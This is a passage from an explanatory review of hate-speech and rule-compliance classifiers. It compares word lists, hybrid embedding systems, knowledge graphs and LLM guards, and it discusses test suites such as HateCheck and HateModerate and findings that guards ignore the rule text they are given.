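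So even this early system combined the two designs. Anyone could read and object to the 200 statements, but an auditor could not easily trace a vector-based score back to one of them.

### What a long word list misses

In *Rule By Example*, Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023) compared a plain list with trained models on three existing datasets. The list had 2,957 entries, mostly slurs and hateful phrases, and each entry was a rule that flagged any text containing it. MPNet is a language model about the size of BERT, but its earlier training made it better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The last row of the table shows a hybrid that links a trained model to the list.

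| F1 | HateXplain | Jigsaw | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.719 | 0.226 | 0.290 |
| BERT | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| MPNet | 0.823 | 0.581 | 0.463 |
| Rule By Example, built on MPNet | 0.837 | 0.604 | 0.476 |

About 59% of the posts in the HateXplain test set count as hateful, so a check that flagged every post would get an F1 of about 0.75. The list's F1 is lower, though it seems fairly good on its own. The other two datasets are more like ordinary traffic, with hateful comments making up about 1% of the Jigsaw test set (from Wikipedia) and about 10% of CAD (from Reddit). The list caught 36% of the hateful comments in Jigsaw and 19% in CAD.

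The word list also raised many false alarms on Jigsaw, where five out of six flagged comments were not hateful according to the labels. Some of these may be due to the labelling, because Clarke and colleagues counted a comment as hateful only if raters had marked it as an attack on someone's identity. An obscene insult that happened to contain a listed word therefore counted as a mistake. On CAD, the list rarely flagged anything, but 59% of its flags were correct, compared with 45% for BERT and 52% for MPNet.

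Clarke and colleagues also generated rules automatically from the phrases that CAD's annotators had highlighted as their reasons for a label. The resulting 2,712 rules caught 84% of the hateful posts, but only 11% of the posts they flagged were hateful. The other CAD list is about the same length but has the opposite problem. A list of slurs misses hate expressed in ordinary words, and adding those words causes it to flag posts that aren't hateful.

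The trained models did better largely because they were trained on labelled examples. Clarke and colleagues also tried training without human labels, using the word list's classifications or variations on them instead. The best F1 scores from these methods were 0.331 on Jigsaw and 0.317 on CAD, much closer to the list's scores than to those of models trained on human labels. An embedding model can extend a list to similar wording, but it can't identify which entries are too broad from the list alone.

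### Tracing a learned verdict to a rule

Rule By Example, the hybrid in the last row, is meant to keep the accuracy of a trained model while giving a rule for each verdict. It pairs every rule with an exemplar, a real training post that the rule flagged correctly. It then uses two neural networks, called encoders, to turn text into vectors. The text encoder converts the post being classified, and the rule encoder converts the exemplars of all the rules that fire on that post. If the two vectors are similar enough, the program labels the post hateful.

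Training adjusts both encoders to reduce a penalty:

L = ½ [Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²]

D is the distance between the two vectors, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Y is 1 if annotators labelled the post hateful and 0 otherwise, and m is a fixed margin.

On the cooking website, suppose the exemplar for the oil-change rule is the question about the hatchback. The permitted question about the deep fryer also triggers that rule. If its vector is 0.2 from the exemplar's and the margin is 0.5, the penalty is ½ × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.045, and training increases the distance until it is at least 0.5, where the penalty is zero. A question about changing the oil in a van is off topic, so at the same distance its penalty is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, and training pulls its vector closer to the exemplar's. The encoders can thus learn unwritten exceptions to a broad rule.

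Rule By Example should be compared with MPNet, the model it is built on. It raises MPNet's F1 only slightly, by 0.014, 0.023 and 0.013 on the three datasets. When Clarke and colleagues built it on BERT instead, the gains were 0.000, 0.039 and 0.012. Its main advantage is therefore that it explains its labels. After labelling a post hateful, the program finds and displays the rules that fire on the post and the exemplars nearest to it.

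The displayed rule may not have caused the verdict. If a rule fires, its exemplar is part of the calculation and may influence the result. But if no rule fires, the program compares the post with exemplars picked at random from the whole rule set, so any rule the later search finds almost certainly had no part in the verdict.

Rule By Example must often catch hateful posts on which no rule fired. On CAD, at least one rule fired on 19% of the hateful posts, but Rule By Example caught 47% of them, so no rule had fired in at least 59% of its correct catches. The same calculation gives at least 52% on Jigsaw and 23% on HateXplain. In these cases the text encoder has in effect learned to recognise hate in general, and the program attaches a rule afterwards as a label. The random choice of exemplars could also change a borderline verdict from one run to the next, unless the operator fixes the selection.

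Even when a rule fires, its exemplar can explain little. In one of Clarke and colleagues' illustrations, a post insults someone with a swear word, and the exemplar offered as an explanation uses the same word in a remark about tuna. A reader learns which word matched but not why the post counts as an attack on someone's identity. Deleting a rule and its exemplar would test whether they affect the decision, but the published comparisons measure accuracy instead.

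Clarke and colleagues also say that an operator can cover new slang by adding a rule and one exemplar, without retraining. This is plausible because the rule encoder can turn any new exemplar into a vector. But the new rule fires only on posts that contain the new term. The scores in the table also come from encoders trained with the whole rule set, so they don't test rules added later.

### A vocabulary beside a language model

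A more recent system keeps the list and the model separate. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built vocabularies of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek from Wiktionary, the volunteer-edited dictionary. They collected every term with a usage label such as "derogatory" or "offensive", a total of 11,310 in English, 3,749 in French and 965 in Greek. They then removed terms that do not inherently demean a group and tagged the rest with the characteristic under attack, such as religion, disability or occupation. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 described each remaining term's meanings and when it gives offence, and two legal experts reviewed the results.

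People did the filtering and tagging for Greek, and the experts checked all 288 final entries. For English and French, Claude did most of this work too. The experts checked a tenth of the 3,904 English and 1,644 French entries and were satisfied with more than 90% of those they checked. An auditor can still read every entry, but most of the English and French ones are a model's work that no expert has reviewed.

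The vocabulary pipeline reduces each word in a post to its dictionary form and looks for matches. A language model then reads the post with the matched term's description and decides whether the term is offensive in that context. Context matters for words like the Greek "αδελφή", which can mean "sister", "nun" or an insult to gay men. A second pipeline doesn't use the vocabulary and instead gives a language model the post, the list of characteristics and some instructions. The model then decides whether the post attacks anyone on those grounds. The system flags a post if either pipeline does.

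To test the system, Liartis and colleagues selected 1,600 tweets. They recruited 18 annotators from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety, and three of them judged each tweet. The table gives precision, recall and F1 in that order. "Small model" means one of two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, one for Greek and the other for English and French.

| | Vocabulary only | Language model only | Either one flags |
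|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.94 / 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.90 |
| English, small model | 0.81 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 1.00 / 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.93 |
| French, small model | 0.94 / 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.73 / 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.87 / 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.92 / 0.83 |
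| Greek, small model | 0.81 / 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.84 |

The vocabularies miss about the same share of hateful tweets in all three languages. With Claude, the 288 Greek entries caught 30% of the hateful tweets and the 3,904 English entries caught 29%. The comparison is rough because the tweets differ between languages, but it suggests that a few common terms account for most of the matches and that much hate speech contains no derogatory term. A longer English list would probably not help much.

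Within that limit, adding the English vocabulary helped. It raised Claude's recall from 0.76 to 0.89 and barely lowered precision. Nearly half the hateful tweets the vocabulary caught were therefore ones Claude had missed on its own.

However, flagging a post whenever either pipeline flags it can never lower recall, whatever the second pipeline contains. Running the same language model again with a differently worded prompt might also have caught some of the missed tweets. Liartis and colleagues partly tested this by telling the model-only pipeline to look for derogatory terms as well. It improved slightly but did not match the combined system. This is decent evidence that the vocabulary's contents matter, although the fairest comparison would have been two model-only pipelines joined in the same way.

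In English, the small model gained nothing in F1 because the extra false alarms cancelled out the extra correct detections. It gained the most in French, where it had missed almost half of the hateful tweets without the vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a newer model might gain less if its training data already covered more of the listed terms. However, Liartis and colleagues argue that averages like these understate the value of a vocabulary for rare or new terms, because such terms seldom appear in test sets.

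The precision figures also depend on how disagreements between annotators are counted. The main results follow the majority, which gives the combined English system with Claude a precision of 0.92. Liartis and colleagues also tested other ways of counting borderline tweets, meaning those on which the annotators disagreed or at least one was unsure. Precision fell to 0.47 when all of these counted as harmless and rose to 0.98 when they all counted as hateful, so about half of the flagged tweets were borderline. Claude without the vocabulary was affected in much the same way.

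The annotators also rated the system's written explanations from 1 to 5. With Claude, the explanations averaged 4.24 for content in English, 4.45 in French and 3.35 in Greek. The small models scored slightly lower in each language. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and wordiness. Greek scored lowest partly because the system flagged more harmless tweets in that language and then produced explanations that justified the mistakes. Those explanations were often still fluent, and Greek averaged 4.12 for fluency.

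These ratings don't show that the stated reason led to the flag. If the vocabulary pipeline flagged the tweet, an auditor can test this by deleting the term's entry. Auditors have no comparable test for the roughly two thirds of correct flags in English that came from the model-only pipeline alone.

### A knowledge graph in the prompt

A knowledge graph can record claims about groups as well as offensive terms. In *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built such graphs from three collections of toxic posts and called the system MetaTox. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from Alibaba, wrote the entries. The researchers told it that a post was toxic and asked it to explain why. The model then turned the post and the explanation into links, such as "white lives matter, is against, black lives matter", and removed any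 it classified as harmless.

Different posts use different names for the same thing, so the next step merged these names. BERT turned each name into an embedding, a clustering program grouped nearby embeddings, and the most common name in each group replaced the others. For example, "LGBT" and "LGBTQ+" became one node. The largest graph built from a single collection had 33,276 links.

Five annotators checked 100 links from each of the three graphs and found 82%, 87% and 89% of them correct. The faults were usually bad formatting or pronouns that didn't refer to a specific person. If the sample is representative, the graph with 82% correct contains about 5,500 faulty links among its 30,347. Very few auditors will read every link, although each one is readable.

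To classify a new post, a language model first lists the people, groups and ideas in it. BERT embeddings match each of these to the nearest node in the graph. The program finds the shortest path between every pair of matched nodes, breaks the paths into links, and ranks the links by how similar their embeddings are to the post's. It drops the least similar links and puts the rest into a prompt, which the language model answers with "hateful" or "not hateful". The graph is explicit, but learned embeddings decide which nodes it contains, which nodes a post is matched to and which links go into the prompt.

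The most informative tests used a collection of implicitly hateful posts, which often contain no slur. Zhao and colleagues compared four methods, first with training data or a graph from the same collection, then with data or a graph from another collection, ToxicSpans. The table gives accuracy, followed by the false positive rate.

| | Material from the same collection | Material from ToxicSpans |
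|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone (uses neither) | 66.3% / 48.4% | 66.3% / 48.4% |
| Qwen shown two similar toxic posts | 66.7% / 43.2% | 63.4% / 43.2% |
| Qwen with the graph (MetaTox) | 73.7% / 12.3% | 73.4% / 11.6% |
| BERT, trained on the collection | 78.7% / 14.2% | 40.4% / 84.2% |

BERT performed best when the training posts resembled the test posts, although Qwen has more than 100 times as many parameters. But when BERT was trained on posts from ToxicSpans, it flagged 84% of the harmless posts and did worse than chance. ToxicSpans may have made the drop more severe, because it was made for marking the toxic words inside toxic posts and so contains few harmless examples. Still, HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive language, also fell to 45.9%, and a platform can't count on future posts resembling its training data.

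MetaTox barely changed. Zhao and colleagues credit the graph with capturing what toxic posts have in common across collections, but the results are also consistent with the graph's content making little difference. On HateXplain, the false positive rate with Qwen was 32.1% with either graph. The evidence from a smaller Llama model is mixed. Its false positive rate on implicit hate was also the same with either graph, but on HateXplain it rose from 38.7% to 67.1% when the graph came from ToxicSpans.

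### When no entry matches

MetaTox's prompt may account for much of the drop in false positives. Under the prompt's instructions, a post is hateful if it has the same meaning as one of the links and is otherwise "more possible to be benign", though the model should also use its own knowledge. Qwen on its own received no such instructions. Qwen on its own flagged a post urging readers to forget "this white nationalist mess", but MetaTox did not, an improvement that Zhao and colleagues attribute to these instructions.

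A hint that leans towards "harmless" will also let more hate through. Zhao and colleagues do not list recall, but one can work it out from their other figures:

accuracy = (toxic share × recall) + (harmless share × (1 − false positive rate))

The accuracy, false positive rate and F1 figures are consistent if about 38% of the implicit-hate posts are toxic, assuming that F1 is averaged over the toxic and harmless classes. For Qwen alone, accuracy is then 0.663 = 0.38 × recall + 0.62 × 0.516, where 0.516 is the share of harmless posts classified correctly, so recall is about 90%. For MetaTox with the ToxicSpans graph, 0.734 = 0.38 × recall + 0.62 × 0.884, so recall is about 49%. The exact values depend on the 38% estimate, but recall is lower with MetaTox than with Qwen alone unless more than about 80% of the posts are toxic.

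So although the false positive rate fell from 48.4% to 11.6%, the share of hateful posts missed rose from about one in ten to about one in two. An operator may well prefer this trade-off, since Qwen alone flagged nearly half of all harmless posts. But for BERT trained on the same collection, the equation gives a recall of about 67% at a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with about 51% at 12.3% for MetaTox with its own best graph.

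MetaTox and the Wiktionary system both combine explicit entries with a language model, but they handle missing entries differently. In the Wiktionary system, if no term matches, the other pipeline judges the post as usual. In MetaTox, if no link matches, the model treats the absence as evidence that the post is harmless. MetaTox can therefore pass a post that the same model would have flagged without the graph, because the graph lacks a relevant link. An auditor can find this rule by reading one sentence of the prompt, and the rule probably affects the results more than any single link does.

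Running the same prompt with no links, or with random ones, would separate the effect of the graph from that of the instruction. The published tests of MetaTox's components instead changed how the links were selected. When Zhao and colleagues stopped ranking and filtering the links, accuracy on HateXplain fell from 73.4% to 70.2%. It fell to 65.4% when they also replaced the shortest paths with all neighbouring links. These results show that irrelevant links reduce accuracy, but they do not establish that relevant links improve it.

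### Stereotypes as relations

A similar control does exist for TIDIER, a system that checks requests to image generators (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026). The paper focuses on prompts such as "a Muslim near explosives", in which no single word is a slur but the combination is harmful. TIDIER's graph has 825 nodes, including 49 concepts (mostly groups of people), 679 offensive or coded terms, and 31 patterns. Each pattern represents a stereotype by joining a type of person, a relation and a class of object.

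The researchers wrote seven of the patterns by hand. A program extracted the other 24 from three collections of hate speech, keeping only combinations that occurred at least 20 times. An auditor can read all 31 patterns in one sitting, unlike MetaTox's tens of thousands of links.

The program first looks for offensive terms. It then breaks the prompt into subject, relation and object, and tests each part against the patterns. For the object, it checks a list of synonyms. If none fits, it accepts any phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.45 with the name of the class, so the mapping step is partly learned here too. If neither step finds anything, the program compares the whole prompt with the embedding of each concept. TIDIER rewrites prompts instead of blocking them, and would turn the example into "a Muslim person walking through an airport".

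The tests used 400 prompts with explicit hate, 400 with implicit hate and 200 harmless ones that mention the same groups. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues compared the full graph with versions that lacked some or all of its links. In one version they kept the number and types of links but rewired them at random.

| Version | F1, explicit hate | F1, implicit hate | Harmless prompts overcorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
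| Terms only, no links | 0.90 | 0.42 | 14% |
| Terms and embeddings, no links | 0.91 | 0.61 | 18% |
| Graph without the stereotype patterns | 0.91 | 0.58 | 11% |
| Graph with links rewired at random | 0.82 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Full graph | 0.91 | 0.81 | 12% |

A flat list detects explicit hate as well as the graph does. For implicit hate, the links make a large difference, and it matters what they connect, because the randomly rewired graph did worse than a flat list with embeddings. No one has tested R2-Guard's rules this way. The graph also helped with unfamiliar combinations. When the researchers removed some specific combinations from the graph but kept the broader categories, F1 on the removed ones was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for terms and embeddings without links.

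These results compare graphs with simpler lists, so they do not show that a graph beats a good trained classifier. The only general language model in the detection test was a small Google model that rewrote prompts. It reached an F1 of 0.54 on implicit hate and overcorrected 82% of the harmless prompts. A large current model might do much better on both measures.

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues also measured what coverage gaps cost, by deleting terms and patterns from the graph. With half of them gone, F1 on explicit hate fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. The prompts may use a small number of common terms, as the Greek vocabulary suggests, or the comparison of whole prompts may have caught what the term list no longer could. Implicit hate was far more sensitive:

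| Terms and patterns kept | F1, implicit hate | With the search for new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The last column includes a procedure for finding concepts missing from the graph. The procedure stores a prompt or image as a candidate if it is unlike every known concept and a separate trained classifier labels it harmful. A program periodically groups similar candidates and proposes new concepts, and people decide whether to add them.

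To test the procedure, the researchers removed some concepts from the graph and sent prompts about them. The procedure picked out 79% of these prompts, along with 3% of the harmless ones. A looser setting raised the figures to 90% and 18%. In one run, 124 stored candidates led to 11 proposals, and the reviewers accepted about four fifths of them. With the approved concepts added, the graph caught 87% of the prompts about the removed concepts, up from 32%.

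The researchers already knew these concepts and could describe them, so hate of a truly new kind may be harder to find. The procedure also depends on the separate classifier. If that classifier does not flag a new stereotype as harmful, the procedure will not propose it to the reviewers, and the graph will lack it until someone notices the gap another way.

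## Tests that change only the wording or only the rule

A content check can score well for a reason unrelated to its policy. Suppose every car question in the cooking site's test set contains the word "hatchback", and no cooking question does. A learned classifier that reacts only to that word would get a perfect score, and so would one that recognises questions about cars. Replacing "hatchback" with "van" in a few questions would tell them apart.

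Each test changes only the wording or only the rule. If the check is repeatable, any difference in its verdict must come from that change. These tests can therefore reveal brittleness and rule blindness, which high accuracy can hide. They can also show whether a check detects a small edit that reverses the meaning.

### Small edits to hateful sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the tests of wording that most later work copies. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, and asked what moderation software gets wrong. Several complained that it removes posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The team used the interviews and earlier research to write 29 tests, each covering one way of using language. Eighteen use hateful sentences, and the other 11 use harmless sentences that closely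 resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

The researchers made most of the 3,728 cases by filling templates with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators judged each case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They then tested two BERT classifiers they had trained on different collections of tweets and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

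| | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred | 89 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| Hateful swearing | 83 | 73 | 100 | 1 |
| Harmless swearing | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Hateful use of a slur | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Reclaimed use of a slur (harmless) | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Quoted hate that the writer condemns | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
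| Hate with altered spelling (five tests) | 44–70 | 38–59 | 68–89 | 0–23 |

Perspective caught almost all the open hatred but also flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". The BERT classifiers did little better. All three could distinguish hateful swearing from harmless swearing, so they did more than match rude words. But when a sentence contained a slur or a phrase about killing or disgust, they mostly based their decision on that slur or phrase and missed the surrounding words that reversed its meaning.

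SiftNinja scored 96% on harmless sentences that negate hate, but this doesn't show that it can recognize negation, because it also missed 91% of all the hateful cases. The tests are therefore informative only when the results for each hateful sentence and its harmless counterpart are compared.

The two BERT classifiers have the same architecture, but they often erred on different sentences. On 19 harmless sentences with one reclaimed racial slur, the first was right 89% of the time and the second was always wrong. On sentences with a reclaimed word for gay people, the first was always wrong and the second was right 73% of the time. The first also classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, against about 70% for each of the other groups, while the second did worst on sentences about disabled people. These differences come from the training tweets, and an auditor would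 not have expected them from reading a written policy or a description of the architecture.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences average nine words and appear without any surrounding conversation.

### What a word list does with the same sentences

Röttger and colleagues did not test a word list, but anyone who has the list can predict most of its results. A plain list flags a listed slur whether the writer uses it as an insult, quotes it or reclaims it, so it wrongly flags all the harmless uses. It also misses any spelling that is not on the list. SiftNinja's results look rather like this. It flagged half of the hateful sentences with slurs, few of the other hateful ones, and four fifths of the reclaimed uses, though these scores alone are not enough to establish how it works.

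Developers can add rules for context. *The Enemy Among Us* (2018) describes an earlier method that looks for a negation word among the four words before a listed term, or grammatically linked to the term. If "die" is listed, this rule would correctly excuse "No Muslim deserves to die", because "no" is among the four words before it. It would not excuse "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting", which contains no ordinary negation word. Adding "stop" to the negation words would fix this, but would also excuse some real abuse.

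On these tests, the learned classifiers often made fewer mistakes than a plain list would. They caught a good share of the altered spellings and let some reclaimed uses through. But the BERT classifiers' mistakes varied by slur and by group, and Röttger and colleagues needed thousands of sentences to find them.

### Newer models on the same tests

Researchers have since adapted the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to languages of Southeast Asia. It also reviews attempts to have language models write the test sentences. The phrasing was more varied, but the intent of a sentence sometimes changed when nobody checked it. A test sentence with the wrong meaning gives a false result, so people still have to read them.

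Early language models still had some of the old faults. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three of them under several definitions of hate speech. Averaged over the definitions, Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 37% of the negated hate. Its error rates on altered spelling were below 8%, but Mistral, another language model, missed about a third of the sentences in one of the spelling tests. Commercial services had similar faults. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them and found that they often relied on the names of groups to predict hate. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate that named no group.

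Today's models do much better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current language models in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. They cannot be misjudging posts that condemn hate as often as Llama 3 did, because that failure alone would make about 24% of the harmless cases wrong and hold balanced accuracy below 0.89. However, HateCheck has been public since 2020, so some of the improvement may come from its sentences being in the models' training data.

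Even so, changing one word could change the verdict. Wang and Song took the 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful, and changed only the group's name. For each template, they compared the error for each group with the average error for the other six. If a model misses the hateful sentence about women but catches it for the other six groups, the difference for women is 1.

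| | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | not clearly above zero |

MiniMax had the lowest accuracy but also the fewest mixed verdicts. The most accurate model changed its verdict on one hateful template in 16 depending on the group named, so a buyer choosing by accuracy would have picked a model that treats groups less evenly than MiniMax does.

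The models' explanations changed along with the verdicts. When Hy4 missed sentences such as "I really can't stand women like you", it tended to describe them as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. When the same sentence was about another group, it usually mentioned that the group was protected. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. They treat an explanation as the model's stated criterion, not as proof of how it reached the verdict. The contrast is still useful to an auditor, because the two explanations can't both be correct readings of the same rule.

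### Tests taken from a written policy

HateCheck varies the form of a sentence, but a platform's policy also contains rules that few test sets cover. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects hateful and harmless examples for each of the 41 hate speech rules that Facebook had published by November 2022. Twenty-eight graduate students searched existing datasets for examples, and GPT-3 wrote more where they found too few. The collection has 7,704 examples, at least 100 for every rule.

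Zheng and colleagues used it to test four classifiers, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. On average, the classifiers missed about a third of the violations in Facebook's two most serious tiers, but 59% in the third tier and 52% in the fourth. One fourth-tier rule bans offering services to change someone's sexual orientation. The students had found only three examples for this rule in the existing datasets, which helps explain why classifiers trained on such data do badly on it. Using the written policy, the researchers found a coverage gap that they could not have found by looking inside the models.

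OpenAI's service misclassified only 1.1% of the HateCheck examples but 36.5% of the HateModerate examples that the researchers had held back for testing. A classifier can handle negation and quotation well and still not match a given platform's policy. Some of the mismatch is legitimate, since OpenAI built its service around its own policy, not Facebook's. The labels are also uncertain, because the students agreed only moderately on which rule each hateful example matched.

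Adding half of HateModerate to the training data of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, cut the model's errors on the other half from 42% to 28%. Its errors on HateCheck fell from 37% to 20%, although false alarms there rose slightly. With fewer hateful examples in the training data, false alarms stayed level but the model missed more hate.

### Adding a definition

None of the classifiers in HateModerate received Facebook's rules. With a language model, the operator can add the rule to the prompt. Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's own definition in the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap for women did not close. Adding it also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention by name.

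Tests on reclaimed slurs give a similar result. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models, mostly from 2024, with Perspective for comparison. It used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. One prompt contained only the task, and another added an explanation of the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use.

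No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Only systems that take their policy in the prompt responded to the explanation, and it changed their written justifications more than their decisions. An auditor who compared only the justifications before and after would think the new policy had worked.

### Removing the rule

Sadhu and colleagues published the most thorough study of this problem in August 2026. They start with a rule that a company must delete personal data within 90 days, and a case in which the company kept the data for 400 days. A guard correctly flags the case, but it also flags the case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. The guard is responding to the story, which sounds like a violation, and would give the same verdict if the rule allowed ten years.

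Some guards cannot respond to a change in the rule because they never receive it. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard classify texts by fixed safety categories instead. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as a limit on what such guards are for, not as evidence about guards that do receive a rule. An auditor can establish this limit from the documentation, but it still matters to a hospital or bank that installs one of these guards to enforce its own regulations.

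The researchers built the Internal Compliance Score as a detector that does receive the rule. It resembles the embedding check on the cooking site. The program gives the rule and the case to an ordinary language model and takes the vector the model computes at the last word. It averages these vectors over some compliant examples and subtracts the average over some violations, which gives a direction from "violation" towards "compliance". It scores a new case by how far its vector lies along that direction.

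Sadhu and colleagues tested the detector on cases from 20 fields of regulation and measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen compliant case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another field | 0.955 |
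| Rule without the case | 0.563 |

The researchers refitted the detector for each row, so it could have learned to use the rule. Removing the rule did not cause a statistically significant drop in performance in any of the 20 fields. The detector kept 99.4% of its performance when they paraphrased the cases, although some other changes to the text reduced it. The detector would have looked sound to an auditor who tested only paraphrases.

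The most telling results come from tests of Latent Policy Guard (LPG), a policy-conditioned guard. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations, each with a list of the violated rule and four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. They then changed the lists but kept the cases the same.

| Change to the list of rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% of the flagged cases become "safe" |
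| Replace it with a rule that permits the same conduct | 7.1% become "safe" |
| Put the same rules in a different order | 92.5% of verdicts stay the same |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% wrongly become "safe" |

LPG, the guard mentioned earlier, nearly always cites the right clause, but replacing that clause with its opposite changed only 13 of the 182 verdicts. Reordering the list changed the verdict about as often. All 200 cases were compliant under the permissive rules, yet LPG still flagged at least 169 of them, so its high catch rate on the original violations is little evidence in its favour.

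Sadhu and colleagues write in their summary that removing the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every guard they tested. This is too strong for LPG, because removing the rule changed almost half of its verdicts. The figures suggest that LPG responds to whether the list contains a rule on the same subject as the case, but hardly at all to what the rule requires.

### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

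Rule blindness went unnoticed partly because the usual benchmarks cannot reveal it. Sadhu and colleagues ran a simple word-counting classifier, which ignores word order, on seven public rule-compliance benchmarks. For most of them, they gave the classifier only the case, not the rule.

| Benchmark | AUROC from counting words | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | solvable by word counts |
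| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | solvable by word counts |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | solvable by word counts |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | solvable by word counts |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | usable |

In SafePyramid, the wording of the rule reveals the label. A program that counts the rule's words and never sees the conversation reaches an AUROC above 0.90, while the conversation alone gives exactly 0.5. In AIReg-Bench, style reveals the label even though human experts assigned it, because the compliant and non-compliant documents are written differently. When someone chooses the label first and writes text to fit it, the wording tends to reveal the label. This problem is smallest in IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed an instruction.

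A high score on the first four benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a guard applies rules. On DynaBench, supplying the correct policy even made LPG worse. Its AUROC was 0.913 with no policy, 0.681 with the correct policy and 0.687 with a policy for an unrelated case. Sadhu and colleagues think the policy text pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the limited amount of text LPG can process.

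### Crossing two rules with two cases

One possible fix is to take a single case and write two rules for it, one that permits the conduct and one that forbids it. Sadhu and colleagues first did this with 208 cases, and Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the Internal Compliance Score all stayed at chance. But a detector could learn to label forbidding language "violation" and permissive language "compliant" without using the case. A better design pairs each of two rules with each of two cases.

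Suppose one rule requires companies to delete records within 90 days, and another requires them to keep records for at least 365 days. One company deleted its records after 30 days and another after 400.

| | Kept for 30 days | Kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep at most 90 days" | complies | violates |
| "Keep at least 365 days" | violates | complies |

Each rule appears once with each verdict, and so does each company. A detector that uses only the rule or only the company therefore always gets two of the four right. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of getting all four right.

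Nor does it help to score the rule and the case separately and add the scores. Call the rules' scores r₉₀ and r₃₆₅, the companies' scores s₃₀ and s₄₀₀, and the threshold for a violation t. To get all four right, the detector needs:

r₉₀ + s₄₀₀ > t and r₃₆₅ + s₃₀ > t

r₉₀ + s₃₀ ≤ t and r₃₆₅ + s₄₀₀ ≤ t

The four scores in the first line add up to more than 2t. The same four scores appear in the second line, where they add up to at most 2t. These totals contradict each other, so no choice of scores works. This rules out any classifier that gives each word a weight and sums the weights. A detector can succeed only by combining the number in the rule with the number in the case.

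Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such groups of four, from eight fields of regulation. These are harder than the example because both rules contain the same numbers. In one group, one rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The other swaps the limits. One case concerns a retail account with $2,500, and the other an institutional account with the same amount. To get all four right, a detector must identify the account type in the case, find the limit for that type in the rule, and compare it with $2,500.

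| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best detector retrained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
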